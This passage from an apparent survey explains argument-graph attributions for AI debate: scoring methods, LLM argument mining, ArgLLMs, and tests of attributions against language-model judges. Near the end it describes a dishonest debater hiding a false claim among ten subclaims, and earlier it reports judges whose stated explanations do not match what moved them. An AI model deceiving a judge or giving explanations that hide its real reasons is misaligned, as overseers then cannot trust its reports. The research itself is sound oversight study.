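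3. It moves all the base scores a small step at once. The step is proportional to 1 divided by the length of the shortest path to the topic, so nearby arguments move further. The topic's own base score moves furthest.
4. It rescores the topic and repeats the process until the topic reaches the desired strength.

For the bridge, suppose the target is 0.2, the basic step is 0.01 and the topic moves at twice that rate. In each round, the safety claim's base score rises by 0.02, the report's falls by 0.01 and the log's falls by 0.005. The claim scores 0.195 after seven rounds and 0.207 after eight, so the search stops.

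Many other base scores would also reach the target:

| Solution | Safety claim | Report | Log | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the report less | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Trust the log less | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Start with more confidence in the claim | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| CE-QArg after eight rounds | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Smallest total change | 0.585 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.254 |
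| Disregard both arguments | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |

The last row is what Yin and colleagues call the trivial solution. It gives the topic the desired strength as its base score and sets every other base score to 0, which always works in a graph without cycles under DF-QuAD or QE. The other rows represent different objections. Someone who doubts the inspector and someone who doubts the ultrasound equipment could both get the bridge reopened with a change of 0.3, and the calculation cannot determine who is right. Which change is smallest also depends on how we measure distance. Changing one argument by 0.3 gives the same total as changing three by 0.1 each, but if we add up the squares of the changes, the total is smaller when the change is spread across three arguments.

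The search also shows how far off the base scores can be before the decision changes, which a ranked list of attributions does not show. If each of the three base scores could be wrong by 0.05, the claim could reach at most 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.166 and would still be rejected. If each could be wrong by 0.1, the claim could reach 0.216 and pass.

Yin and colleagues tested CE-QArg under QE with δ set to 0.1. They generated 100 random binary trees with 127 arguments each and compared the full algorithm with versions that lacked one or both of its main features: counting attacks to find directions and taking larger steps near the topic.

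| Version | Average total change | Average run time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 16.52 | 1.52 seconds |
| Larger steps near the topic | 4.04 | 1.16 seconds |
| Counting attacks | 22.03 | 0.02 seconds |
| Both features (CE-QArg) | 4.33 | 0.01 seconds |

All four versions reached the target every time. On graphs with cycles and 100 arguments, the version without either feature succeeded in only 78 per cent of cases, while CE-QArg always succeeded. CE-QArg took 36 seconds on average on the largest trees, which had 21,845 arguments.

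The perfect success rate on trees is expected, because every argument in a tree has only one path to the topic and the algorithm always adjusts it in the right direction. If it kept going, it would push the topic's strength to 1 or 0, so with small enough steps it must come close to any target on the way. The reductions in the size of the changes and in run time are more informative. The answers could be hard to use, because CE-QArg adjusts every argument connected to the topic. In a tree of 127 arguments, a total change of 4.33 is about 0.034 per argument. An auditor would probably prefer a larger change to two or three arguments that someone could check.

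In *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, Kampik and colleagues let the user specify which base scores may change, and aim for a desired order of several claims instead of a desired strength for one. For example, an auditor could fix the base scores of the answers and let only those of the evidence change. Their search adds up how far the claims are out of order and changes the permitted base scores to reduce that total. They tested it under DF-QuAD on randomly generated layered graphs. When every base score could change, it found a solution in at least 99 per cent of cases for each type of graph. It often did worse when only the scores in some layers could change, and allowing more scores to change generally helped.

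A failed search does not prove that the order was secure, since the algorithm may have stopped too early or become stuck. Kampik and colleagues prove that no solution exists when the order of two claims has to change and none of the permitted arguments has a path to either. They prove the same for two claims that have exactly the same attackers and supporters and whose own base scores must stay fixed. For example, if "reopen the bridge" starts at 0.6, "reopen one lane" starts at 0.5, and the crack report is the only argument that bears on either, no change to the report's base score can put the second answer ahead, so the judge's choice between them depends only on their own base scores.

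## Turning a debate into a scored argument graph

Every dispute so far has come with its graph already drawn, but a real debate is only text. Computing an attribution first requires picking out the arguments, deciding which ones attack or support which others, giving each a base score and choosing a semantics. People can make these decisions, but most recent systems use language models. Only the last step, the forward pass, is mechanical, and its numbers are equally exact whether or not the graph is right.

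### Finding the arguments

*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that performs every step on a debate transcript. A language model trained for this task tags each argument and leaves background information untagged. In earlier tests against human annotations, the model had an F1 score of 0.92. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses items or invents them. Alfano and colleagues tried the system on ten short debates they created, and it found about ten arguments in each.

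How a transcript is split into arguments affects attribution. Suppose it reads "the inspection found a crack, and the ultrasound log records it". If the model tags this as one argument with a base score of 0.75, the safety claim still scores 0.125 under DF-QuAD. But the combined argument receives the whole attribution of −0.375, and no method can divide it between the report and the log.

Arguments can also disappear before the tagging starts, if the system works from a summary. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, built DF-QuAD graphs from European Parliament debates and from AI-written summaries of those debates. One provision, on continuing a programme to improve regulation, scored 0.47 based on the transcript but 0.89 based on a summary by Claude Haiku. The summary kept three direct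 supporters of the provision and only one attacker.

### Labelling attacks and supports

The usual way to find the arrows is to show a model two arguments at a time and ask whether one supports the other, attacks it or does neither. To test this method, Cunningham and colleagues had experts in EU politics label 481 pairs of arguments. Two experts labelled each pair and agreed 76.6 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 74 per cent of pairs, and the cheaper Haiku 4.5, which built the graphs, on 68 per cent.

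A model that labels each pair of arguments correctly with an independent probability of 0.74 would get all three pairs in the bridge dispute right only 41 per cent of the time. Twenty arguments form 190 pairs, and the same model would mislabel about 49 of them. Newer models may do better, but if experts disagree on almost a quarter of pairs, some pairs probably have no single correct label.

Models do better when they only have to say which side an argument is on. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 was right 91.9 per cent of the time when choosing between "for" and "against". Its accuracy was 78.0 per cent on another dataset, which also included sentences that were not arguments. On that second dataset, the most common mistake across the models tested was to treat a neutral sentence as an argument, and asking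 the question in four wordings and taking a vote raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points. Even a perfect score on this task would not be enough to draw the bridge graph. We could know that the crack report and the ultrasound log both count against reopening the bridge without knowing whether the log supports the report or attacks the safety claim directly.

In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) tested the harder task of finding and labelling the links between passages in persuasive essays. A first model estimated the probability of each label. If its confidence was too low, two models argued for the two most likely labels and another model decided. The best version used this debate for 14 per cent of the 2,407 pairs of passages and had an average F1 of 0.585 over the three labels. F1 for attacks was only 0.427, although the test contained just 42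 of them. Debating every pair lowered the average to 0.561. Baba and Chudziak warn that language models may confidently assert links that the text doesn't contain.

Clear rebuttals are easier to find. *GRASP* (2026) used a debate website where people had written a counterpoint to each point. Six models gave these pairs an average attack score of 0.756, much higher than they gave to other pairs. In a free-flowing debate, it is often less obvious which argument a speaker is answering.

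Alfano and colleagues build the graph from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the three labels. They draw an attack or support arrow if that label's probability p is above 0.5, and give it a weight of 2p − 1, so a probability of 0.9 produces a weight of 0.8. They had no human labels to compare with, so they counted how often a speaker appeared to attack their own arguments. These self-attacks made up 7 per cent of the attacks, compared with 18 per cent when they asked the model for a label directly. However, the prompt names the author of each argument, so a model could score perfectly on this measure without using the arguments' content, by labelling every pair by the same speaker as support and every other pair as attack.

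### One wrong arrow in the bridge example

An annotator could easily mistake the ultrasound log for a direct attack on the safety claim, because it counts against that claim. The table compares this mistake and three others with the correct graph. All base scores are 0.5, and the attributions are for DF-QuAD.

| Recorded role of the log | Verdict, DF-QuAD | Removal, report | Removal, log | Shapley, report | Shapley, log | Verdict, QE |
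|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the report (correct) | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.3125 | −0.0625 | 0.368 |
| Attacks the safety claim | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.1875 | −0.1875 | 0.25 |
| Supports the report and attacks the claim | 0.0625 | −0.1875 | −0.1875 | −0.219 | −0.219 | 0.226 |
| Attacks the report | 0.375 | −0.125 | +0.125 | −0.1875 | +0.0625 | 0.431 |
| No link | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.4 |

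The first two graphs have the same DF-QuAD verdict, 0.125, but different explanations. The report matters more than the log in the correct graph, while the two matter equally in the mistaken one. The DF-QuAD formula for the verdict is the same in both graphs, so the mistake can't be detected from the verdict or the gradients.

The difference matters if someone discredits the report. Deleting the report raises the safety claim to 0.5 in the correct graph but only to 0.25 in the mistaken one. If the bridge reopens at a score of 0.3, an auditor with the mistaken graph would wrongly conclude that the report was not pivotal. Under QE, the mistake also changes the verdict from 0.368 to 0.25, so comparing verdicts with an independently drawn graph could expose the mistake.

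The third row of the table shows what happens when a system records a shortcut as well as the correct link. This may be a common problem for the system from Alfano and colleagues, which drew arrows within about 80 per cent of the pairs it considered. In such a dense graph, many arguments affect the topic both directly and through other arguments, so their attributions depend heavily on whether the extra arrows are correct.

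### What the arrows leave out

Some links are missing because the system never checks for them. Alfano et al. and Cunningham et al. allow an argument in a transcript to attack or support only earlier arguments, which keeps the graph free of cycles. But if a speaker mentions the ultrasound log before anyone mentions the crack report, the system cannot record the log's support for the report, because that link would point to a later argument. The log then has no effect, as in the last row of the table. Baba and Chudziak compare only passages in the same paragraph. That works for most links in essays, but in a debate it would miss a reply given several speeches later.

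Unstated premises cause a different problem, because a premise that isn't in the graph can't receive an attribution. The crack report counts against reopening only if the crack makes the bridge unsafe, which nobody in the example says. Omitting that premise also leaves no obvious place for the reply "the crack is in a decorative panel", which accepts that the inspection found a crack but denies that it makes the bridge unsafe.

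We could record this reply, with a base score of 0.9, as an attack on the crack report. Under DF-QuAD, the report's strength would fall from 0.75 to 0.3, the safety claim would rise to 0.35, and the reply would get a removal attribution of +0.225. But an auditor could misread the report's low strength as doubt that the crack exists. We could instead reduce the weight of the report's attack on the safety claim. This represents the dispute more accurately, but a reply recorded only as a lower weight gets no attribution. A better solution is to add "the crack makes the bridge unsafe" as a separate argument, although someone then has to decide how to connect it. A support arrow to the report isn't quite right, because it strengthens the report without making the objection depend on this premise.

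One claim may also affect several others. "The inspector was not qualified" (0.5) attacks both the crack report (0.9) and the safety claim. With both attacks, the safety claim scores 0.1375 under DF-QuAD. Some systems allow each argument only one outgoing arrow, so the safety claim's score would fall to 0.025 if only the attack on that claim were kept, or rise to 0.275 if only the attack on the report were kept.

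Another option is to include the argument twice, once for each attack. The verdict stays at 0.1375, but the attributions change. Deleting the original argument lowers the safety claim's score by 0.0875. Deleting only the copy that attacks the claim raises the score by 0.1375, and deleting only the other copy lowers it by 0.1125. If an auditor learns that the inspector was qualified, they have to correct both copies, which requires a record that the two are the same argument.

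### Assigning base scores

The simplest method gives every argument the same base score. Cunningham and colleagues used 0.2 for everything said in the debates and 0.5 for the provisions under discussion. They report that using 0.15 or 0.25 for the debate arguments did not change their main conclusions. But in a long debate, even low scores can combine to almost the maximum effect under DF-QuAD. A provision with 20 supporters and 15 attackers, all of strength 0.2, has a score of 0.512, and deleting one supporter lowers it by only 0.0014. A score near 0.5 may therefore mean that a provision had many arguments on both sides, even if one side had clearly more.

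A language model can instead score each argument separately, but the scores depend on how we ask for them. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tested five models on three text-scoring tasks. Changing only the format, range or sign of the rating scale shifted scores by an average of about 0.10, after conversion to a common scale, and moved about 20 per cent of texts into a different category. More detailed scoring instructions did not help. If the scores for the report and the log both shifted by 0.10, the DF-QuAD verdict on the bridge could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.18.

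The ARGORA system from Jin and colleagues sets an argument's base score by averaging three scores: how relevant the argument is to the task, how well the evidence supports it and how sound its logic is. It never assigns exactly 0 or 1, since extreme base scores can make the final strengths insensitive to attacks and supports. One weakness of averaging is that a well-supported but irrelevant statement that scores 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 still gets a base score of 0.63.

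Alfano and colleagues ask a model for a score and then adjust it according to how predictable the argument's wording is, given the preceding text. The adjusted score is

base score = stated score × (1 + predictability − average predictability),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Predictability is 0 for the least predictable argument in the debate and 1 for the most predictable. The adjustment more than doubled the standard deviation of the scores, from 0.11 to 0.25, while the average barely changed. They describe the new distribution as more meaningful, but a wider spread does not make the scores more accurate. Predictable wording is not evidence that a claim is true, and a debater could probably make an argument more predictable by repeating phrases from earlier in the debate.

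Small errors in base scores don't necessarily change attributions much. In the language-learning graph from *Explaining Arguments’ Strength*, raising the base score of the argument about young brains from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the attribution of its support for the claim only from 0.1134 to 0.1182.

The semantics can also change what a base score means. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a rule that passes scores through a logistic curve, so that arguments without attackers or supporters have strengths between 0.50 and 0.73. Such an argument has a strength of 0.50 even if its base score is 0. The paper also cautions that final strengths are for comparison and are not calibrated probabilities. A score of 0.125 for the safety claim does not mean that the bridge has a 12.5 per cent chance of being safe.

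### Argumentative language models

An argumentative language model, or ArgLLM, has a language model write the arguments instead of extracting them from a text. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, designed the method to check whether a claim is true. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those, making seven arguments including the claim. The model then outputs a confidence percentage for each argument, which becomes that argument's base score. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength, and the system labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

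Nobody has to label the arrows, because the system requests each argument as either an attack or a support. The model may still write an "attack" that doesn't undermine its target.

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, using 500 claims from each. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical exam questions. They compared the method with asking the model directly whether the claim was true, asking for its confidence, and asking it to reason step by step. The claim's own base score was either 0.5 or the model's confidence in it. The table shows the share of correct answers for two of the models. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the shallow version and the second for the deeper one.

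| Dataset and model | Direct answer | Confidence only | Step by step | ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | ArgLLM, claim starts at model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.74 / 0.75 |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.65 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
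| MedClaim, GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.80 |

ArgLLMs that start from the model's confidence are about as accurate as the other methods, but adding arguments changes their accuracy by no more than 0.02 compared with using the confidence alone. Most of their accuracy therefore seems to come from the claim's base score. Removal and Shapley attribution explain only how the other arguments change that score, so they could miss the main reason for the verdict.

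Freedman and colleagues emphasise that users can see how an ArgLLM reached its verdict and contest it. In one example, the system wrongly labelled a claim false because of an attacking argument with a base score of 0.9. A user who noticed the argument's faulty reasoning could lower that score to 0.5, which would change the label to true. Freedman and colleagues prove that in a tree, under DF-QuAD, such a change never moves the claim's strength in the wrong direction. It may have no effect, though, as when someone discredits only the cable objection or only the pier objection. They suggest using attributions to choose which arguments in a large graph people should check by hand.

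The model's confidence scores depend on how we obtain them. In a pilot test on 200 claims, changing only the request for scores raised Mixtral's accuracy from 0.56 to 0.71. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared asking the model for a confidence score with three methods that infer confidence from how much repeated answers vary. Asking was best in 25 of 36 settings and not significantly worse than the best method in the other 11. In one setting with GPT-4o mini, accuracy was 0.748 when the model was asked for a score and 0.512 with the worst alternative. The models tested were fairly small, and each experiment ran only once.

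These tests evaluate the base scores by whether the final label is correct, which is a weak test of the attributions. A system could label every claim correctly and still be badly wrong about which arguments mattered. Suppose the crack report should have a base score of 0.7 and the ultrasound log 0.3, but a model swaps them. The DF-QuAD verdict on the bridge is 0.105 either way, but the log's removal attribution changes from −0.045 to −0.245.

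### Predicting the outcomes of real debates

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, applied these ideas to debates between real speakers. They collected 2,186 cases from six datasets, including public debates, US Supreme Court cases and discussions about deleting Wikipedia articles. The task was to predict an outcome, such as which side won more audience support, from a transcript with the result removed.

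In Qnt-Arg, a language model writes an argument from each speaker's perspective, based on what that speaker said, and decides whether it attacks or supports the predicted outcome. In the deeper version, the model then writes one supporting and one attacking argument per speaker and chooses a target for each. It separately scores the validity of each argument and of its link to the target, so a true but irrelevant statement can have a high base score and a low weight. A second model, built to score fixed answer options, provides the outcome's base score.

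| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, deeper version | 64.64% |
| Language model asked directly | 74.38% |
| Second model alone | 76.99% |
| Qnt-Arg, deeper version | 78.41% |
| The same, with the outcome starting at 0.5 | 74.75% |
| The same, with one score for each argument and its link | 76.72% |
| The same, with both changes | 72.37% |

With both changes, Qnt-Arg resembles the ArgLLM in this comparison except that it builds its arguments around the speakers. It is still almost 8 percentage points more accurate, which suggests that basing the arguments on the actual debate helps a lot. But as with ArgLLMs, much of the accuracy comes from the starting score. The full graph is only 1.42 points more accurate than the second model alone. When that model's confidence was at least 0.8, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33 new ones.

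Han and colleagues also describe a debate about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, which the side in favour won. The second model gave that outcome a score of only 0.385, but Qnt-Arg raised it to 0.5261. Without two of the rebuttals, the score would have been 0.4918, below the threshold of 0.5. Together, the two rebuttals therefore have a removal attribution of about +0.034 and are pivotal.

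But the model wrote those rebuttals and was allowed to add reasons from its own knowledge, so perhaps nobody in the debate made them. An auditor would need a link from each argument to a passage in the transcript. Otherwise, the attribution could credit the outcome to something the audience never heard.

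## Checking an attribution against what moved the judge

So far, a formula has produced every verdict, and the attributions have explained that formula. In AI debate, a person or a language model usually reads the transcript and decides, so an attribution means something different there.

If the graph computes the verdict, an attribution is a fact about that computation, and anyone with the arrows and base scores can check it. They can confirm, for example, that the crack report has a removal attribution of −0.375 under DF-QuAD. Jin and colleagues claim this advantage for ARGORA, whose attributions they say are verifiable because they trace the system's own decision rule. Even if the graph misrepresents the debate, the attribution still correctly describes how the graph led to the verdict.

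If a judge reads the debate and decides, the graph is only someone's reconstruction of how the judge weighed the arguments. The report's attribution of −0.375 is then a hypothesis that the judge would have been much more confident that the bridge is safe without the report. That hypothesis could be wrong, because the judge may have skipped the report and sided with the better writer.

### How often a graph and a judge disagree

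Han and colleagues gave a language model the arguments from their Qnt-Arg graphs and asked it to predict the outcome. It was right in 73.92 per cent of the 2,186 cases, compared with 78.41 per cent for the graph calculation. Showing the model the arrows, weights and scores as well raised its accuracy only to 75.07 per cent. The model and the graph calculation must therefore have reached different verdicts in at least 98 cases when the model was shown only the arguments. They must have differed in at least 73 when it was also shown the rest of the graph, so a model given every number in a graph doesn't necessarily follow the graph's rule.

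ARGORA allows a similar comparison. A language model acts as judge, reading a compressed transcript and rating the candidate answers without seeing the graph or its scores. In the tests with GPT-4o mini, the answer it rated highest differed from the graph's in 136 of 2,454 cases, or under 6 per cent. But in most cases all the experts had proposed the same answer, so the judge and the graph could not differ. In the 635 cases where the experts proposed different answers, the rate was 21 per cent. An independent judge might differ from the graph more often, because in these tests the same model also set the graph's base scores.

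When the graph and the judge disagree, ARGORA looks for a single arrow whose deletion would make the graph's answer match the judge's. It deletes the arrow only if the judge's confidence in its answer is at least as high as the graph's confidence in its own, and if the closer match outweighs the disturbance to the graph. The deletion corrects the graph's answer, but it does not show that the judge ignored the argument whose arrow was deleted, since deleting a different arrow might have worked too.

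Agreement on the verdict is also weak evidence about the reasons, because two graphs can give the same verdict but different attributions, as they did when the ultrasound log's arrow was misplaced.

### Deleting a claim and asking the judge again

We can test an attribution by changing what the judge reads:

1. Write down the graph's predictions before running the judge.
2. Run the judge several times on the original transcript, and record each verdict along with the judge's confidence in the main claim.
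3. Delete one claim and run the judge the same number of times on the edited transcript, with the same instructions.
4. Do the same with a control version, which lacks a passage of similar length that has no bearing on the main claim.
5. Compare the shift caused by deleting the claim with the shift in the control version and with the prediction.

Human judges can't forget the original transcript, so each version needs a different group of people, assigned at random.

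This procedure tests removal attributions. To test gradient attributions, we would weaken the claim slightly, for example by changing "the inspection found a crack" to "the inspection probably found a crack". To test Shapley attributions, we would need transcripts with many different combinations of claims. In each case, it is fairer to compare the direction and order of the shifts than their exact sizes, because a judge's confidence of 0.3 may not mean the same thing as a final strength of 0.3.

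The bridge dispute has only two arguments besides the main claim, so we can test every combination. The table gives the DF-QuAD predictions for the safety claim from two possible graphs.

| Arguments in the transcript | If the log supports the report | If the log attacks the safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Report only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Log only | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.125 | 0.125 |

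Only the transcript with the log alone distinguishes the two graphs. If the judge's confidence falls on that transcript, the second graph describes this judge better, even if an expert would draw the first.

### Random variation

A judge may change its verdict even when the transcript stays the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran four language-model judges ten times on each item at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Verdicts flipped at rates ranging from 0.13 per cent for a Claude Haiku model to between 5 and 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that frontier judges change 2 to 9 per cent of their verdicts when given the same prompt again or the same prompt with a random string added.

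Individual cases can be much less stable than the average. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the flip rate from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini, and from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini. But GPT-4.1 mini still varied on 7 of 29 questions at temperature 0, and on one of them its flip rate was 50 per cent. An auditor therefore has to measure the variation on the debate being audited.

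*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) runs each unchanged prompt three times and counts how often pairs of verdicts disagree, to measure the judge's random variation. It attributes to an edit only the flips beyond this baseline, and treats an excess of more than 5 percentage points as large enough to matter. A control edit is a further safeguard, because a judge that is stable on identical text might still react to any small change.

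The number of runs depends on the size of the shift. If the judge gives only a yes or no, and its verdicts are close to evenly split, the number of runs needed for each version is roughly

m = 3.92 / d²,

where d is the shift in the share of "yes" verdicts. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If deleting the crack report shifted the share by 0.375, about 28 runs would be enough. A shift of 0.125 for the log would take about 250. Confidence scores usually need fewer runs, because they can register a change too small to flip the verdict.

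### Replies, length and order

Deleting a claim from the transcript can leave behind statements that refer to it. If a reply to the crack report is "the crack is in a decorative panel", the judge can still infer that someone reported a crack. The judge can also infer this from the ultrasound log, which "records the crack". Deleting the report from the graph cuts every path through it, but the edited transcript may still contain most of the report's information.

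Such leftovers are likely in AI debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the instructions tell debaters to counter their opponent's critiques over three rounds, so later speeches refer to earlier ones. An auditor has three options:

- Delete the replies as well, which measures the effect of the whole group. The graph's prediction must then also be for the group.
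- Reword the replies so that they no longer mention the deleted claim, which risks changing their meaning.
- Ask the debaters to continue from the point where the claim would have appeared, which also measures what they would have said instead.

Deleting a claim also shortens one side's case and moves the remaining arguments. Language-model judges can favour longer answers or answers in a particular position, so either change could shift the verdict. Replacing the claim with neutral text of the same length avoids both changes. *Jagged Judges* also presents the two sides in both orders to check whether order alone changes the verdict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests a wider range of such influences by manipulating debates about who committed a crime, with six language models as simulated participants. An argument graph does not represent these influences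 unless someone adds them.

### Judges who already know the claim

A judge may know the deleted claim from elsewhere. A public debate may be in a language model's training data, and an engineer might expect an old bridge to have cracks. The verdict then stays the same after the deletion, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the claim had no influence. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) addresses this problem for models that answer questions from supplied documents.

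A simple check is to ask the judge for a verdict before it sees any arguments. If it already rates the bridge as unsafe, the deletion test will probably underestimate the crack report's effect. The auditor could also replace the report with "the inspection found no crack". But this adds a new argument for safety, so the shift in the verdict combines the effect of removing the report with the effect of adding its replacement. The graph's prediction has to include the replacement too.

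A judge can also work out a deleted point for itself, which is common in tasks where it sees the whole problem, such as checking a computer program. A claim can then persuade the judge even though deleting it would not change the verdict, as with the redundant objections about the cable and the pier.

### The nearest experiment on debate judges

No published study appears to have deleted individual claims from AI debates, rerun the judge and compared the shifts in its verdict with attributions from an argument graph. The nearest experiment deletes whole rounds. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model answered a programming or logic problem, another criticised or endorsed the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The experiments used 976 programming problems, 120 logic puzzles and five pairings of debaters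 and judges.

In three pairings, having the critic debate the first model, rather than letting the first model argue alone, raised the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points. But removing the rebuttals changed the judge's verdict in only 1 to 6 per cent of cases. That is no more than the random variation reported for many judges, so the rebuttals may have had no effect.

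A graph that gave most of the credit to the rebuttals would probably be wrong for these three judges, even if it looked reasonable. Elasky and colleagues did not delete the claims in the critic's opening speech separately, so the result can't show which claim mattered.

They also examined how the judges used the criticism. In the three successful pairings, the judge nearly always checked the answer for itself when a critic was present. In the other two, it often just summarised what the critic had said. When gpt-oss-20B was the judge, it made such a check in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. The critics in these two pairings were also no better than the judges at recognising correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the pairings failed for that reason or because the judges checked less. A judge that checks the answer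 may base its verdict on a step of its own reasoning, which an argument graph drawn from the transcript would omit.

### Methods from neighbouring fields

Researchers have tested attributions by deletion more thoroughly for language models that answer from documents. *ContextCite* (2024) repeatedly removes random parts of the context, measures how the likelihood of the model's original response changes, and fits a weight for each part. It then checks whether the weights predict the effects of further random deletions, and whether deleting the highest-ranked parts makes the response much less likely.

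Both checks would work for debates. An argument graph also has the advantage that we can rescore it for any combination of claims without assuming that their effects add up. Comparing its scores with the judge's on random combinations would therefore test how well it handles redundancy and rebuttal, as well as how well it ranks single claims.

Repeated deletion requires many model runs. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) tries to predict the effects of deletion from attention weights, which show how a model uses earlier text when generating the next word. This takes fewer runs but requires access to the model's internal calculations, and the predictions still need checking against some actual deletions.

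Two papers apply Shapley values in settings closer to debate. *SAVOIR* (2026) divides credit among the utterances in a conversation according to how much each improves the expected outcome of the rest of the conversation. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides credit among cooperating AI agents using the record of a single run, with a method that matches ordinary Shapley values under stated conditions. Neither replaces a deletion test on a judge, because *SAVOIR* values an utterance by what follows in the conversation, and the record of a single run does not show what the judge would have done without a claim.

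### Why not ask the judge?

Judges often give reasons for their verdicts, but those reasons may not be what moved them, although comparing an attribution with the stated reasons would take much less work than rerunning the debate.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) tested this on medical exam questions. It changed one piece of information in a question, such as the patient's mental status, and measured the effect on the model's answer. It then compared the effect with how often the model's explanations mentioned that information. On one question, Claude's explanations always mentioned the patient's vital signs, although changing them had an effect of only 0.07. GPT-4o mentioned the patient's mental status in only 10 per cent of its explanations, although changing it had one of the largest effects.

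*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found a similar problem in language models that judged summaries. When the researchers changed the summaries' labels, the judges often produced explanations to fit the new labels. More structured instructions reduced the problem. The study covers only summarisation and reports no confidence intervals, so we can't infer from it how common the problem is among debate judges.

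An attribution may match the judge's explanation even though both are wrong. If they differ, the explanation can help identify which claim to delete next.

### Do attributions help people decide?

An accurate attribution could still fail to help the person reading it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) showed people an AI system's predictions, with or without written explanations. The explanations made people rely more on the predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate on average. People who saw only the prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

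Those explanations were written text, but according to the paper, a meta-analysis reached a similar conclusion about explanations based on features or rules, which often did not improve decisions more than the AI prediction alone did. Attributions to arguments could do better if people used them to find claims to check, but Jin and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. A good trial would plant a false claim in each debate, give only some auditors an attribution, and compare how often each group found it in the same time.

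### Debates that follow a single line

The design of a debate also affects what an attribution can explain. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the debaters follow one line of dispute through a much larger tree of possible arguments, so the judge is not expected to see every relevant argument. If both debaters play well, the winner of that line is evidence about what the whole tree would show.

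In their example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bob wins.

We can draw this as a chain of attacks on the claim that Alaska is the best choice, with all base scores at 1. DF-QuAD gives Alaska a final strength of 0. Bali and the expedited service each have a removal attribution of −1, and the passport objection has an attribution of 0 because Bob's reply completely defeats it. These attributions describe the chain correctly, since Alaska would have won without Bob's last statement.

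But deleting that statement only shows what the judge would have decided if Bob had said nothing in its place. If no expedited service had been available, Bob might have found another answer to the passport problem or recommended a different destination from the start. Irving and colleagues say that the reason for the correct answer is the whole tree of possible debates, and most of that tree is missing from the transcript.

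An auditor can learn more by running the debate again with the statement forbidden. If Bob still wins with other arguments, the statement decided that debate but the answer did not depend on it. If he now loses, the statement is worth checking carefully. This takes more work than rerunning the judge, and the result depends on how well the debaters find alternatives.

The judge may also have relied on Alice's silence. When a strong opponent leaves a statement unanswered, the silence is some evidence that no good answer exists. The graph records only the statement, so the attribution assigns the effect of both the statement and the silence to the statement.

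### Verdicts that depend on many small doubts

Some debates have no single decisive claim. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that a large number is prime by making ten claims, each that the number has no factor in a particular range. Both debaters can show with a quick test that the number is not prime, but neither can find its factors. So the honest debater knows that at least one of the ten claims is false, but can't say which. This is an example of the obfuscated arguments problem.

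*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then chooses a subclaim whose probability seems wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim further. At the last level, a human judges the remaining question. The prover earns rewards for correctly identifying errors in the estimator's probabilities. If a claim has ten subclaims and neither debater can locate the flaw, the estimator can spread its doubt over all ten, and the prover can't reliably earn rewards by challenging any of them.

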